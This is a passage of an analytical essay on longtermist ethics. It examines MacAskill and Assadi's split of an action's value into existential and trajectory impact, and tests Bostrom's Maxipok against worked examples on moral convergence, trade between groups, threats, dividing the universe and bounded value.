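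Finally, they guessed that flourishing was 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels its greater neglectedness. Combining their ranges with a scale factor of 100 makes extra work on flourishing between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on survival. With a scale factor of only 1.9, the range is 0.19 to 19. They concluded, much more cautiously, that flourishing is at least comparable in priority to survival. The caution is sensible because the inputs are guesses, and tractability is the least certain. Even with a scale factor of 100 and the highest guess for neglectedness, also 100, flourishing would lose its advantage if it were 10,000 times less tractable. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, examined how expansive the most plausible form of longtermism is and reached no firm conclusion.

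### Splitting an action's value in two

The 2025 model compares whole problems, but Maxipok is a rule for choosing actions. In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* gave the corresponding formula for single actions. It compares each action *x* with a baseline action *b*, in which you waste the time or money you control. Pₓ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if you take action *x*, and Kₓ is the expected value of the future if you take it and no catastrophe occurs. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline.

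If a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of action *x* is PₓKₓ and its gain over the baseline is

ΔEVₓ = PₓKₓ − P_bK_b.

Adding and subtracting PₓK_b leaves the total unchanged and lets us group the terms:

ΔEVₓ = (PₓK_b − P_bK_b) + (PₓKₓ − PₓK_b)
= (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the value it adds by changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. "Trajectory" is narrower here than in Beckstead's usage, where preventing a catastrophe also counted as a trajectory change.

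This example applies the formula to the three imagined futures worth 0, 50 and 100. In the baseline, Standing by, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding the worst future, and the future's average value is 75 if it does. Guard, Improve and Clamp down are as before. Rescue moves fifteen percentage points of probability from the worst future to the middle one.

| Action | P | K | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
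|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.82 | 75 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Improve | 0.80 | 81.25 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Clamp down | 0.90 | 55.6 | +7.5 | −17.5 | −10 |
| Rescue | 0.95 | 71.1 | +11.25 | −3.75 | +7.5 |

Clamp down does well on the only thing Maxipok measures but badly overall. Rescue has a negative trajectory impact for a different reason. It adds middling futures to the ones that survive, which lowers their average value without making any of them worse. A negative trajectory impact is therefore not always a sign of harm.

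The division of the total between the two terms is also partly a convention. MacAskill and Assadi multiplied the change in survival by the old value of the future, K_b. Multiplying it by the new value, Kₓ, and the change in value by P_b would give the same total, but Clamp down's existential impact would fall from 7.5 to about 5.6. When an action changes both quantities only slightly, as most real projects do, the two methods divide the total in nearly the same way.

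### Maxipok and Dichotomy made precise

MacAskill and Assadi used the two terms to turn Maxipok into a claim that could be true or false. In the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, they wrote, an action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. For illustration, near-best might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and close to near-best might mean 88%. If this is true, nobody who looks for the best actions will find one that does much less for survival than the alternatives. (A commenter on Forethought's forum post thought this much stronger than the rule of thumb they had once accepted.)

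The claim is false if Rescue isn't available, because Improve is then the best action overall but has no existential impact. If Rescue is available, it is best on both measures and the claim is true.

Their precise version of Dichotomy concerns the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. It holds that the distribution of this difference over possible futures is very strongly bimodal "no matter what actions we take", with a large share of the probability near zero, another large share around some high value, and very little in between. Dichotomy would therefore be false if somebody could move a good part of the probability into the gap, even if possible futures formed two clusters today.

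Dichotomy alone does not imply precise Maxipok, so MacAskill and Assadi added two assumptions, which they called fairly innocuous and did not dispute. The first is that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophic cluster. The second is that any gain from moving futures around within a cluster is very small compared with the gap between the clusters. Given Dichotomy and these assumptions, trajectory impact can add only a little to the value of any near-best action, so nearly all of that value must come from existential impact.

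As the case of the strong world government showed, gains within a cluster must also be small compared with the risk reductions people can achieve. Even a very tight cluster does not guarantee this. Suppose that all good futures have values between 99 and 100, all catastrophes have a value of 0, and survival is nearly certain. If the best available project reduces the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point, it is worth about 0.01. A project that improves every future in which humanity survives by a tenth of the cluster's width is worth about 0.1, or ten times as much.

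### The price of a strong world government

In Strong World Government, forming the government removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century but makes all future civilization 5% less valuable. Refusing it is the baseline, where the probability of survival is P_b = 0.99 and the value of the future if humanity survives is set at K_b = 1. Forming it gives P = 1 and K = 0.95.

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
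- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Total: −0.04

Bostrom's original rule still recommends accepting the government. The precise claim fails too, because refusing is the best option overall but has an existential impact of zero, when an option with an impact of +0.01 was available.

If the risk is *r* instead of 1%, the government's existential impact is *r* and its total impact is *r* − 0.05, so the break-even risk is 5%. The threshold is higher if the government doesn't eliminate the risk. If it only reduced the risk to 2%, the expected value would be 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, so forming it would be worthwhile only if the original risk was above 6.9%.

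This one coherent example is enough to prove that maximizing the chance of avoiding catastrophe can make the expected future worse, even for someone who cares only about the long term. It doesn't show that existential risk is unimportant. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, the argument doesn't reduce the absolute value of lowering that risk. In the example, the benefit of preventing bioterrorism is +0.01 however much harm the government does.

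Real governments would rarely face only these two options. Suppose they could also monitor laboratories and the sale of synthetic DNA, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% without making the long-run future worse. This is the best of the three options, with a total impact of +0.009, and it achieves 90% of the greatest available existential impact, so precise Maxipok is now true. Someone who follows Bostrom's rule to the letter still chooses the world government, because a 100% chance of survival is higher than 99.9%. Precise Maxipok can therefore be true in a decision where following the original rule would do harm. A sensible user of the rule would presumably not choose the world government just to remove the last 0.1% of risk, but would have to consider the quality of the future to decide this.

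The case also compares a one-century benefit with a permanent cost. If the 1% risk recurred every century and only the government could remove it, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be 0.99⁶, or 94.1%. That is less than the 95% of value that remains under the government, so forming it would be better, provided that nearly all the value of the future lies beyond those six centuries. If a technical defence arrived within a few decades, not forming the government would again be better.

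MacAskill and Assadi stipulated both percentages. Anyone facing the real choice would have to estimate the risk from terrorists, the government's chance of lasting, and how much a permanent loss of diversity and freedom would matter to civilizations nobody can yet picture. Underestimating the risk by a factor of six would be enough to reverse the decision, and the published estimates of extinction risk that MacAskill cited in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

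## Whether surviving societies would converge, trade or divide

The oldest support for Dichotomy is Bostrom's 2013 remark that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible path over time. Its plausibility depends on how precisely a society must steer to reach that path, and on what would make it do so.

### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, published in August 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that the target is very small. ("Eutopia", literally a good place, is their word for a near-best future.) One of their models treats the value of the future as a product of factors, each scored between 0 and 1. One factor might be how people treat digital minds, another whether they have the right idea of what makes a life go well, and another how much of the reachable universe they put to use. If a society scores 0.8 on five such factors, its future is worth

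0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or a third of the best feasible value, although none of the scores looks bad. If it scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth, the product is 0.1. The average of those five scores would be 0.82.

Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives a similar calculation in which ten factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.35. The factors are multiplied because one bad thing can spoil many good ones, as chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. Multiplying makes sense for goods that mix within the same lives, but less sense for separate places, because a wasted galaxy does not spoil a flourishing one far away and their values add up.

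The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* objects that a model with no scores below 0 leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing negative scores would not repair the model, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number. The post also suggests that if there are hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only 10⁻²⁰ of the best one, which would make flourishing more important than survival even if progress on it were extremely hard. That figure is possible (200 factors at 0.8 come to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰), but the conclusion holds only for someone who could fix most of the factors together. Raising one factor from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the future an eighth more valuable whether there are five factors or 200, and raising the chance of survival by an eighth has the same effect.

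A narrow target does not by itself produce two clusters. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. One future in 32 is then worth 1 and one in 32 is worth about 0.03, but 20 in 32 are worth 0.125 or 0.25, so the values form a single cluster. They would form two only if the factors tended to be high together or low together, as they would in Cotton-Barratt's account, where a civilization either makes decisions reliably well or doesn't.

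Moral views also differ in how wide a range of futures is near-best. The range is wide on an *easygoing* view and very narrow on a *fussy* one. Total utilitarianism is fussy, since a paradise on Earth that leaves every other galaxy empty would lose almost all of the possible value. The main easygoing views are those on which value has a low upper limit.

Answering readers' questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described another easygoing view. Someone might care only that their own neighbourhood of the universe goes well and that the rest contains nothing repugnant. He thought views like this were less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed". He also warned that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be wildly better than the world today, with real joy and freedom, even though fussy views encourage people to think of it as barren.

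One reader in the thread accepted that the target is narrow but asked why anyone should aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse had compared reaching it to sailing to a small, remote island. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship passing through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship. If we will probably miss the island, a good and stable region that we can reliably reach may be the better goal. This counts against Dichotomy, because such a region would be a middling future that people can deliberately bring about.

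### Whether people would find the target

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that the future need not be poor just because the best futures are a small target, since a guided process can hit a small target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but engineers found one, and natural selection produced wings more than once. MacAskill and Moorhouse then considered what might guide a society towards the best future.

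The simplest possibility is that most people with power discover what is good and act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse called this WAM-convergence, for "widespread, accurate, and motivational". It requires people to care about the good *de dicto*, which means wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would carry on even after learning that something else was better, cares about the good only *de re*. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would, in good conditions, work out what is valuable and bring it about.

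Some evidence supports this optimism. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have improved over a few centuries, and values in industrial countries have moved in the same direction.

But people with different values can easily agree about health because it is useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who values pleasure, and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences would both start by curing diseases. With far more power to reshape lives, the hedonist might move towards undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which would be worth little to the person who values satisfying them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the present to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but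 they will end up far apart if they walk 100 miles in slightly different directions.

Social pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a divine revelation while the US government was pressing the church hard to end the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If people share values today because they fear disapproval or conflict, their values may diverge when that pressure eases.

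The history of moral progress is also weak evidence because we judge it by the values it produced. If another country had industrialized first, people might now hold different values and regard those as progress. Total utilitarians can't be sure there has been progress overall. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. And the groups that won better treatment in the past did so in large part through their own protests, strikes and persuasion. Chickens and potential people cannot do this, and digital minds might not either if their makers design them never to complain.

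Advanced AI could make people much better at moral reasoning. Bostrom compared the most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy at all. With superintelligent advisers, each person could run billions of simulated reflections lasting millions of years. This would remove many errors of fact and logic, but people might still not want to follow the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the example of someone who buys their partner a birthday present despite suspecting that endless ethical reflection would persuade them to spend the money on a stranger. Bentham's Bulldog pointed out that nobody consulted moral philosophers before building the first factory farm, and doubted that the world would listen if a superintelligent AI condemned eating meat. His one-in-ten odds of a near-best future rest mainly on the chance that people would defer to such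 advice.

The case against convergence applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, and discovering them takes vast intelligence, they may seem alien to most people. If believing these truths is enough to motivate people to act on them, those who like their present goals have a reason not to learn them. If belief isn't enough, everyone could know the truths and ignore them, just as many people think they ought to give more to charity but don't.

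If there are no objective moral truths, people must rely on their own ways of reflecting, which leave too many questions open. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined two people who both become classical utilitarians. To agree on the best future, they would still have to agree on details that their shared human nature doesn't settle: what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of experiences, many of them still unknown, are the best.

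This argument is strongest against people who expect humans to agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. If only a narrow range of futures is near-best, something about the world would have to lead people to agree on it, and that would presumably lead other kinds of minds there too. The argument is weaker against easygoing views, on which two utilitarians could choose slightly different pleasures without losing much value.

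*Beyond Existential Risk* imagines an immortal ruler who controls everything, so the value of the future depends mainly on what this ruler wants. The ruler might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it, and would face no pressure to change from rivals or cultural evolution. MacAskill and Assadi concluded that futures under such a ruler could lie almost anywhere on the scale of value, which is enough to refute the claim that convergence is inevitable. The example does not show how many surviving societies would fall short of a near-best future, because a lasting world dictatorship may be unlikely and many of the worst ones would already count as existential catastrophes.

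Dichotomy could still hold despite some of these objections, because the better cluster of futures does not have to be near-best. If cultural evolution pushed every surviving society into the same mediocre form, all of them would be about equally good, and survival would still be the only thing worth influencing. MacAskill and Assadi doubted this as well, because they expected later generations to understand evolutionary pressures well enough to coordinate against them.

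### Rich people with a weak conscience

A more promising argument needs only a slight concern for the good. Economists call a utility function *quasilinear* if it has the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where f levels off as x grows and g rises in a straight line. Here x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. A second house adds less to someone's happiness than the first, but saving a second life is as good as saving the first. As people get richer, each extra dollar spent on themselves does less for them, until a moral use of the dollar becomes more attractive.

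For example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and let g(y) be y divided by a million, with both amounts in dollars. An extra dollar spent on yourself adds 1/x and an extra dollar spent on moral aims adds a millionth, so you spend the first million on yourself and everything above it on moral aims. Someone with $2 million gives half, and someone with $1 billion gives 99.9%. If their moral concern were a thousand times weaker, they would keep the first billion, but with $1 trillion they would still give away 99.9%. The people who decide what happens to other galaxies may be millions or billions of times richer than we are, so on this argument they would direct nearly all their resources to moral aims even if they cared about them only slightly.

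MacAskill and Assadi accepted that most cosmic resources would go to preferences that do not level off, but they doubted that these would be moral preferences. Some people might want to live as long as possible, collect galaxies or build endless temples to a favoured god. A weak moral preference that does not level off can direct nearly all of a very rich person's spending, but it directs none if another such preference is even slightly stronger. If the person in the example also gets 1.1 millionths of a unit from each dollar spent on collecting galaxies, collecting beats moral spending at every level of wealth, and the amount they give drops from nearly everything to nothing.

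Competition can have this effect even when each person's desire levels off. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive has no use for more money once they hold that position. But if many people want it, each has to keep gaining wealth to get or stay ahead of the others, and together they can absorb unlimited resources.

Billionaires' current giving offers a small test of the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. If a simple version of the argument were right, they would give much more, since few of them can still have unmet material needs. This is the only direct evidence offered, and it counts against the optimists. It isn't decisive, because some billionaires may be saving to give later and because the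 argument concerns people vastly richer than they are.

Saving might also favour altruists. People who care about all generations equally have less reason to spend now, so their wealth should grow faster. If it grew by one percentage point a year relative to everyone else's, altruists who started with the same wealth as others would have about 20,000 times as much after 1,000 years. After 50 years, though, they would have only 1.6 times as much, and the important decisions may come sooner than that. People with bad or mistaken aims can also save patiently.

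### People who want to do whatever is right

One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's paper gave a better defence of convergence. Suppose future decision-makers care about the good de dicto, meaning that they want to promote whatever is good, and are unsure what that is. Each then has evidence that the others lack. Theorems show that rational people who start from the same assumptions and fully share their opinions cannot go on disagreeing. If the decision-makers pooled what they knew, their confidence in the various moral theories should therefore converge, and so should the futures they choose. The reader contrasted them with two people, one who simply wants to help chickens and one who simply wants to help cows. Sharing information would not bring those two together, because they don't disagree about any fact.

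This reply has the advantage of working whether or not the decision-makers get the right answer. Even if they all made the same mistake, their futures would be similar, and Maxipok needs only a single upper cluster. But the theorems require common starting assumptions, and two utilitarians who weigh experiences differently do not share these. The reply also applies only to people who care about the good de dicto, meaning they want to do whatever is in fact good. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that most people today would reject the idea of following their idealized reflections, or find it confusing.

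Decision-makers who foresee that moral arguments will change their minds could first commit their resources irreversibly to their present purposes. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives this as one reason why objective moral truth would not guarantee convergence. Decision-makers might also arrange never to hear the arguments. Either step requires someone who is sophisticated enough to foresee being persuaded and still prefers not to be. MacAskill and Assadi thought it more likely that people would hear the arguments and not care enough.

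MacAskill and Moorhouse advised against trying to acquire power yourself, even though that might seem the best way to get a future you would approve of if nobody converges. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you controlled everything. Increasing your power a hundredfold might raise that to a millionth. Now suppose instead that humans, AI systems and aliens would broadly converge, with survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add about a millionth of the best feasible value. They thought a person could do better than this in a lifetime, so it makes sense to act mostly as if convergence is possible.

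That comparison assumes that the best future matters equally in both worlds, although in one of them "best" only means best by your own values. MacAskill said he would care more about what happened in the convergent world, but admitted that this was a much more debatable reason. If the advice is right, it slightly strengthens the case for Maxipok, because survival is worth more in worlds where survivors tend to get things right.

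### What a minority could buy

A near-best future may not require most people to agree on the right values. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the most likely route to one was for some people to find those values and trade with everyone else. Similarly, a collector who loves Roman coins can end up with most of the coins showing Julius Caesar while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because other people would rather have the money.

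Groups could trade galaxies in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 equally rich galaxies. A majority with common-sense values owns 99% of each one and cares only about the Milky Way. A minority of total utilitarians owns the other 1% of each and values them all equally. Without trade, the minority achieves 1% of the value it could get by controlling everything. If it exchanges its share of the Milky Way for the majority's share of every other galaxy, it achieves 99.9%, and the majority goes from 99% to 100% of what it wanted. A minority of one in a million could offer the same kind of bargain, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that trade might work even if only about one person in a million had the right values.

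Two groups can also pool their resources if one kind of society would satisfy both. Suppose one group values bliss, the other values wisdom, and each controls half of all resources. Each gets half of what it wants if they use their shares separately, but might get 90% if together they fill the universe with beings who are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent negotiators could find such arrangements and write contracts that nobody can break, which would remove two of the usual obstacles to trade.

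These gains disappear when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If the majority wanted to fill every galaxy with temples, it would have no reason to give up 999 of them. Groups that look similar can be the worst trading partners. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship serves both gods.

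The number of people with unlimited wants therefore matters as much as the number with good values. MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, then so is about one in 100 of those with unlimited wants, who would be the serious bidders for distant galaxies. Trade with easily satisfied people might then raise the altruists' share of the universe from 0.1% to about 1%, and leave the rest to others with unlimited wants, such as collectors and temple builders. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that trade is important only if the people with the right values are a minority with significant power, which seems a very specific set of conditions. The galaxy example shows that they need hardly any power if everyone else is easy to satisfy,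 but the objection holds when they compete with other insatiable groups.

If people bargained over the universe today, many would give up the distant galaxies in exchange for a comfortable life, because they still have a lot to gain from x in U = f(x) + g(y). Once they are very rich, they will have all the x they want and can gain only through g(y), so a small offer will no longer satisfy them. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or if a majority votes to ban something that only a minority cares about.

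### Threats

Someone who can offer you resources to do good can also threaten to do harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used for things he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. In both cases, Bob would think the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

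Executed threats could cancel much of the future's good even if they used few resources. Suppose that a galaxy devoted to harm is ten times as bad as a well-used one is good. If executed threats take up 5% of all resources and the other 95% goes to the best possible use, the future is worth 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.45 of the maximum. The total falls below zero if threats take up just over 9%. If the harm is a hundred times as bad, 1% is enough to cancel all the good. Many moral views give bad things more weight than good things, and some kinds of harm may take fewer resources to produce.

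Forethought also considered a reader's suggestion that blackmail would become less common if there are objective moral truths, since more intelligent people would judge their own moral views more accurately. It replied that many people might still not act on the right views. This seems correct, because Alice's threat depends on Bob's values and her own indifference, not on any mistake. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, in which case they would lose resources to people who are willing, even if nobody carries out a threat.

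MacAskill and Moorhouse admitted that they had not looked into threats very deeply. There is little public writing on threats, partly because researchers worry that discussing them could make them more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it was worth trying hard to prevent threats, but they were unsure that all sides would accept a legal system that did so.

On balance, these arguments made MacAskill more optimistic. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after first encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5% to 10%. Trade accounts for much of the hope, but it does little to support Dichotomy, because where rivals compete for the same resources or carry out threats, the result can fall anywhere between the best future and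 something worse than extinction.

### Dividing the universe

Different groups may keep their own territories, a possibility that MacAskill and Assadi regarded as one of the two most general objections to Dichotomy. As in Beckstead's example about wealth, the value of the whole future then depends on what share goes to groups that use it well, which could be 3%, 40% or 85%. Even if each territory is either superb or worthless, the total can lie anywhere in between. The same applies to individuals who spend part of their wealth well and part badly.

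People could in principle affect these shares. Giving better moral views slightly more representation when settlement begins would slightly improve the whole later history of the universe without preventing any catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog argued that if survival would otherwise guarantee a near-best future, using only half of space well loses as much expected value as a 50% chance of extinction. The objection holds only if the shares last, and how long the first owners could keep their territories is a separate question.

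One reader thought that division supports Dichotomy instead. If vast numbers of groups settle the universe, the good and bad territories should average out, so every future in which humanity survives would be worth about the same. The priority would then be to survive until settlement.

The arithmetic is right if the groups are independent. Suppose each group has equal territory and a 10% chance of using it as well as possible, and otherwise produces nothing. The expected share of territory in good use is 10% however many groups there are, but the result typically lies closer to that average as the number of groups grows. With *n* groups, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ *n*).

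| Number of groups | Chance that none uses its territory well | Standard deviation of the share in good use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30 points |
| 10 | 35% | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3 points |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.3 points |

With a single group, the future is worth either 0 or 100, which fits Dichotomy exactly. With ten groups, a third of futures are worth nothing and most of the others are worth 10, 20 or 30. With 10,000 groups, about two-thirds of futures are worth between 9.7 and 10.3, and 95% are worth between 9.4 and 10.6.

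So the surviving futures form one cluster instead of two, far from the best. Extinction adds a separate spike at 0. If nobody can change the 10%, Maxipok is the right principle to follow. But averaging across groups removes only the effect of luck. If better institutions or moral education raised every group's chance from 10% to 11%, the whole cluster would move to 11, making every surviving future a tenth more valuable. If the chance of survival is 80%, this adds as much expected value as raising that chance to 88%.

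Changing one group out of 10,000 adds only a hundredth of a point, so work on individual territories would achieve very little. Influencing all of them could achieve much more. This could be possible because the groups will probably descend from the same few cultures and may rely on AI advisers from the same few companies. These common origins would also make the groups less independent than the calculation assumes. Suppose that shared influences before settlement are equally likely to give every group a 2% or an 18% chance of doing well. The average chance is still 10%, but with 10,000 groups, nearly all surviving futures would be worth about 2 or about 18 points, and adding more groups would not narrow the gap.

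Averaging also reduces uncertainty less when territories are unequal. If one group held half of the universe and thousands of small groups shared the rest, the standard deviation would be about 15 points. Adding more small groups would barely lower it, because most of the uncertainty would come from what the largest group did with its half.

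## Whether the scale of value itself produces two clusters

Futures could fall into two clusters of value even if surviving societies never came to share the same values. If value levels off once a civilization reaches a decent size, most survivors will be close to the maximum, however differently they develop. If one use of resources is vastly better than the others, societies that adopt it will have near-best futures, and all other futures will be almost worthless by comparison.

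### A ceiling on value

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses bounded total utilitarianism to illustrate the first possibility. Add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, counting 0 for anyone who never exists, and apply a function f that always rises but never passes a certain limit:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises almost in a straight line near 0 and then flattens out as it approaches 1. If value follows this function, extra wellbeing always makes the world better, but by less and less.

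MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time, living in freedom and peace with very little animal suffering. They wrote that, according to common sense, no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value has no upper bound, some futures are good enough. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, and a similar utopia around each of them would be 10²² times as good, so the gamble would have an expected value of 10¹⁹ common-sense utopias. If value has a low upper bound, the common-sense utopia is already near it and the gamble is terrible.

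A ceiling on value also rules out *fanaticism*. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines this as the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, that probability of some larger finite good is better than the smaller good for certain. People can reach this view by small steps. Suppose you can create a happy world for certain, but could make it a thousand times larger by accepting a 1% cut in your chance of success. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one. After 2,000 trades, your chance of creating anything is about two in a billion. With a ceiling, you eventually refuse another cut, however large the prize. Russell calls this refusal "timidity" and finds it implausible too, but anyone consistent must accept one or the other.

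Whether a ceiling on value produces two clusters depends on how high it is. Suppose all wellbeing in history so far totals 1, a common-sense utopia would add 1,000, and utopias around every accessible star would together add 10²⁵. Let value be V = tanh(total ÷ c), where a larger c means that more wellbeing is needed to get near the limit.

| Future | Wellbeing added | V if c = 0.1 | V if c = 300 | V if c = 3 × 10²⁴ |
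|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Utopias at 1% of stars | 10²³ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Utopias at 10% of stars | 10²⁴ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Utopias at every star | 10²⁵ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With c at 300, extinction is worth almost nothing and every other future in the table is near the maximum, as Dichotomy requires. With c at 0.1, past history has already brought total value close to the maximum, so extinction would lose almost nothing and there would be little reason to worry about the far future. With c at 3 × 10²⁴, good futures are again spread across the whole scale.

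MacAskill and Assadi concluded that the ceiling has to fall within a fairly small range, whose size depends on which futures are likely. If many surviving civilizations stay near Earth, c has to be roughly between 1 and 1,000 in this example. But if nearly all of them fill at least 1% of the stars, c can be anywhere from 1 to about 10²³. The objection is therefore weak against people who expect survivors to spread through space.

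### What else is in the universe

Because f applies to the total, how much a new life adds depends on how many other lives there are. What we should do today could then depend on how happy people were in ancient societies, or on whether aliens are thriving in a galaxy we will never see. MacAskill and Assadi called this implication absurd. The dependence on other lives violates *separability*, the principle that adding the same unaffected lives to two options never changes which is better.

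Unbounded views also have trouble with separability. Russell imagines a lottery, W, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Two happy people come into existence if that happens on the first flip, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but create one fewer person for each outcome, so both are worse than W. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there.

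Russell then links X and Y with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one person and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. Each still has the right odds, but together they always create exactly as many people as two copies of W. The pair is therefore both worse than the two copies and identical to them. Russell concluded that either separability is false or the number of happy lives is not all that matters. This lottery is impossible in a finite universe, but it shows that separability remains in doubt even if we give up the ceiling on value.

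The size of the universe weakens the case for two clusters in another, more serious way. If the universe already contains an enormous amount of wellbeing, humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over so small a change. Suppose aliens enjoy 10³⁰ units of wellbeing and c is also 10³⁰. Utopias around half the accessible stars would then have 50.0002% of the value of utopias around all of them. The value of the human future is again nearly proportional to what people achieve, so intermediate outcomes fill the gap between the clusters. If c were much lower, the aliens would already have brought the universe to the ceiling, and human survival would add practically nothing.

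Someone could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to life that originated on Earth. But they would have to explain why a person pursuing the impartial good should care where a happy being's ancestors came from.

### Suffering without a floor

A limit on how good the future can be does not imply a limit on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi described a "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen (option A) or build a powerful technology (option B). The technology has a probability *p* of bringing civilization to a painless end before the suffering begins. Otherwise, it causes the same suffering for ten times as many beings.

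Suppose the smaller hell is worth −1 and ten times as many victims make it ten times as bad. Option A is then worth −1 and option B is worth −10 × (1 − *p*). B is better only if 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, so *p* must be above 0.9. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the condition as *p* less than 0.1. This looks like a slip, because *p* is the chance of a painless end, and 0.1 is the upper limit on the chance of the larger hell. Under the printed condition, one would choose the technology only when it was very likely to multiply the suffering.

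The argument still works after the correction. If badness had a floor, the smaller hell might already be close to it, at −0.995, with the larger one at −1. B would then be better whenever *p* was above half a percent. The decision-maker would then have to accept a 99% chance of ten times as much suffering in exchange for a 1% chance of preventing it, which few people would find reasonable. MacAskill and Assadi judged it very implausible that badness has a floor, since it seems one could always make a hell twice as bad by making it much bigger.

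If there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, the case for two clusters fails. Bad futures could have any value from zero to far below it, and the best option might be to make some of them less terrible. Dividing the universe between groups also becomes more dangerous. If the upper limit is low, one well-run territory could bring the world close to it, but only if the other groups produced nothing bad enough to cancel that good.

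Survival itself might then have negative expected value. Let the common-sense utopia be worth 1, and let a hell that uses up one star system be worth −1. A hell that uses all 10²² is worth −10²². If survival leads to that hell with probability *q* and to the utopia otherwise, its expected value is

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 10²²,

which is below zero whenever *q* is more than about 1 in 10²². With *q* at one in a trillion, it is about −10 billion. On this view, as MacAskill and Assadi noted, one of the best things to do might be to promote human extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

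That is a strong objection to a ceiling without a floor, but a supporter of bounded value can accept both bounds. A ceiling is attractive partly because it stops tiny chances of immense goods from deciding everything, but without a floor, tiny chances of immense evils would do so instead. Russell calls this "negative fanaticism" and considers it natural, though not logically inevitable, for the positive and negative forms to go together. Someone who wants to avoid both forms needs a floor as well as a ceiling, and has to accept the awkward verdict on Infernotopia.

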